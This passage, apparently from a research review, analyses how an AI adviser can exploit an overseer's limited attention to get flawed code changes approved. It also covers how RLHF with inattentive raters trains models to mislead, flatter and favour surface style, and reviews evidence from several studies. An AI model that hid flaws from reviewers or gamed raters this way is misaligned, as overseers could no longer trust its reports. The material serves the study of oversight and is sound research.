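An overseer who is unsure whether an adviser is dishonest has less reason to distrust its reports. Suppose 5% of changes have flaws, and an adviser who wants to hide them writes a long report for every flawed change and a short one for every sound change. An overseer who knew this would reject every change with a long report. Now suppose the overseer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the adviser is like this, and that an honest adviser writes long reports for half of all changes, whether flawed or sound. Because honest advisers also write long reports, a long report raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to just 6%. Accepting is still the better choice, so the dishonest adviser's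 flawed changes are accepted.

Competition between advisers is a more reliable safeguard, because a reader who can learn as much from a rival doesn't need to know why the first adviser withheld something. But the rivals must have different aims. Two agents built on the same model, or two that both gain from approval, might leave out the same facts.

A reader can also stop using an adviser that has proved useless, and needs only a record of its results to do so. This protection is weak because an adviser can give readers just enough to keep them, as the platform does in Hébert and Zhong's model. It doesn't protect an overseer at all if they accept changes without reading them and never learn which ones had flaws.

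An independent summary depends least on knowing the adviser's aims, because it makes checking easier whether or not the adviser is honest. The overseer still needs to know who wrote the summary and what the writer stands to gain. All of these models also assume that the adviser's statements are true, but the persuasion experiments give reason to doubt that AI systems instructed to persuade will say only true things. A summary therefore protects the overseer only if its writer checks the agent's claims against the code instead of condensing what the agent wrote.

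## Training AI on judgements made with limited attention

An AI system can learn to exploit inattention even if nobody intends it to. Developers train language models partly on judgements of their answers by people who also have limited attention. If these people miss a flaw, the training treats a flawed answer as a good one.

### Learning quality from votes

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person, called a *rater*, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such votes to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores each answer, so that differences in score match the votes. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

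The usual link between scores and votes is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A wins 73% of the votes, its score is 1 higher than B's. If the votes split evenly, the two scores are equal.

Raters often work quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), they took just under a minute per judgement on average. Members of the public may take even less care. The French government runs a site, Compar:IA, where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote. The paper on its data, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

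### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds limited attention to this picture. The log odds of a vote for A over B become

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem to a rater who took in everything relevant. The *attention multiplier* $\beta$ is how strongly that difference affects the vote, and the default $\eta$ covers any leaning unrelated to $\Delta$, such as a preference for a familiar format. The weighted logit rule has the same form, with $\beta$ equal to $1/\lambda$.

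A nearly even vote can therefore mean that two medical answers are equally good, or that one omits a dangerous side effect and few raters notice. If $\Delta$ is 3 in the second case but $\beta$ is only 0.03, the better answer gets 52% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers almost the same score.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Unequal attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In an example with the same structure as one of Xing's, an AI writes three versions of a function, A, B and C, with true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. B and C differ only in one line, where C has a bug, so raters easily spot the difference. A solves the problem in another way and is hard to compare with either. Each pair gets the same number of votes.

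| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Votes for the better version | Votes implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 63% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 65% |

The majority picks the better version in every pair, but no set of scores can match all three votes. If A is 0.2 above B and B is 1.0 above C, then A should be 1.2 above C, but the votes imply a gap of only 0.2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model spreads this mismatch of 1.0 roughly equally over the three pairs, which is enough to put B above A. The fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C.

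Counting majorities would rank the versions correctly. But Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual training process treats one vote per pair as enough, so there are no majorities to count.

Training then enlarges the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard training objective, which multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by $e^{k(r_B-r_A)}$, where $k$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the language model at first writes code like A and code like B equally often. After training with $k=10$, it will write code like B about three times as often as code like A, and with $k=30$ more than 25 times as often. The model therefore learns to favour code whose merits are easy to see over better code.

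### Why more votes don't help

Collecting more votes would only give more precise estimates of the same 55%, 55% and 73%. A more sophisticated reward model wouldn't help either. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate quality, attention and defaults, because for any set of true qualities, some defaults would have produced the same votes.

Even with one pair and no default, votes are very inefficient when attention is low. Suppose the true difference is either $\delta$ or $-\delta$, and a developer wants to know which with a chance of error of at most $\alpha$. The number of votes must satisfy

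$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

With $\delta=1$ and a 5% chance of error, the developer needs at least 4 votes if $\beta$ is 1, at least 324 if it is 0.1, and at least 32,400 if it is 0.01. If $\beta$ is zero, no number of votes is enough. If there is also a default in favour of the worse answer, extra votes can make the wrong conclusion look more certain. For example, if quality adds 0.1 to the log odds of the better answer and the default subtracts 0.2, the worse answer wins 52.5% of the votes.

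### Length and style

A consistent default, such as preferring longer answers, does not make judgements of different pairs inconsistent with each other. The Bradley-Terry model fits it perfectly by giving longer answers higher scores.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, controlling for which AI wrote each answer and for other features of its style. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 8% higher if it was one standard deviation longer. The advantage of bold text was 16% when people voted after a single question but only 3% after a longer conversation. This may be because people rely less on appearance as they read more, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

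Longer and better organised answers may also actually be better. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the site's ranking of AI systems for formatting, the adjusted ranking was no closer to the results of seven capability benchmarks. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), efforts to stop reward models from favouring long answers can also go too far and leave the models favouring short wrong answers over correct ones.

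A reward model's scores depend more on response length when the votes used to train it carry little information. Wu reversed some votes at random before training reward models on them. When half were reversed, the votes contained no information about quality, and the scores followed length more closely than before.

### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing searched 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, another public comparison site, for mismatches like the one between the three functions. Mismatches made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each language model had a single true score. Chance would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time.

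The effect is small, however. After a rough correction for noise, using one score per language model loses about 0.001 bits per vote. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. Unequal attention is only one possible cause, since pooling votes from people who want different things can produce the same pattern.

In a second dataset, which records the true differences, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally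 close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

### How closely the model follows rational inattention

Xing says that rational inattention motivates this model but doesn't strictly imply it. The weighted logit rule gives a reader's choice probabilities in one state, but Xing applies the same form to overall vote shares. Xing also lets the multiplier and default take any value for each pair, whereas in the original theory they follow from λ, the prior and the payoffs.

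The wrong ranking and the minimum number of votes depend only on the multipliers, whatever determines them, so both results would hold even if raters allocated their attention badly. The disadvantage of this looseness is that the model doesn't predict which comparisons will have low multipliers.

Under a strict Shannon cost, with the same λ for every comparison and no defaults, the log odds would be proportional to the true differences, so the fitted order would be right. The wrong ranking in the example depends on some differences being harder to see than others, as they were in Dean and Neligh's experiment with coloured balls.

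### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes mistakes harder to catch. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards for the story answers came from reward models based on earlier human judgements, and those for the programs came from two simple tests chosen to imitate how people check code. They then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

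| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, reward model from general votes | 9.4 | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 30% | 48% |

After training, the answers were hardly more correct than before. The judges were putting in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

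Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the stories at all. In Xing's terms, the multiplier on correctness was close to zero, so the training could reward little except sounding right. When they repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because human judges can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, but their findings make the original result better evidence about training with a judge who cannot check than about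 RLHF in general.

Other studies have found that approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers with a perfect rating rose to over 80% after RLHF, while unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

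OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it after three days and blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. People can like flattery even when they read it closely, so it doesn't depend on inattention, but ratings train it into an AI in the same way as a flaw that raters miss.

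### Getting more attention into each vote

When attention is low, the information in a vote grows with the square of the multiplier. If a developer can pay for a fixed number of hours, doubling the time per comparison halves the number of votes. The total information still doubles if the extra time doubles the multiplier. If the extra time raises the multiplier by less than about 41%, the developer would get more information from a larger number of quick votes. Careful votes also make quality count for more relative to the default, because their multiplier is higher.

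Some forms of closer review take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters who marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a plain choice. But asking for reasons doesn't guarantee attention. Wu had 50 raters choose between two answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the time they didn't notice. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

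Selecting consistent raters has a similar weakness, because they may still be wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer, for example, is perfectly consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Evaluation aids can help more than extra time when a flaw is hard to see. A test that ran all three functions would expose C's bug immediately, whichever version a rater compared it with. Human effort is most useful on claims where the AI is unsure, because people outperformed the AI on those claims in the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' study. But raters may check less themselves when they have an AI aid, and an aid trained on similar votes may miss the same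 flaws the raters do.

Collecting response times would require no extra work from raters. Standard datasets don't yet include them, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In their model, a rater gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Echenique and colleagues use the times to estimate the average preference of raters who disagree, which cannot be determined from votes alone.

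Response times are less reliable for finding hidden flaws. A rater who skims two answers, sees no difference and picks one after ten seconds looks like a rater who chose quickly because of a strong preference. The model of Echenique and colleagues assumes that all raters share a threshold, which is false if some are more careful than others. A simpler use of response times would be to discard votes that came too quickly for the rater to have read both answers.
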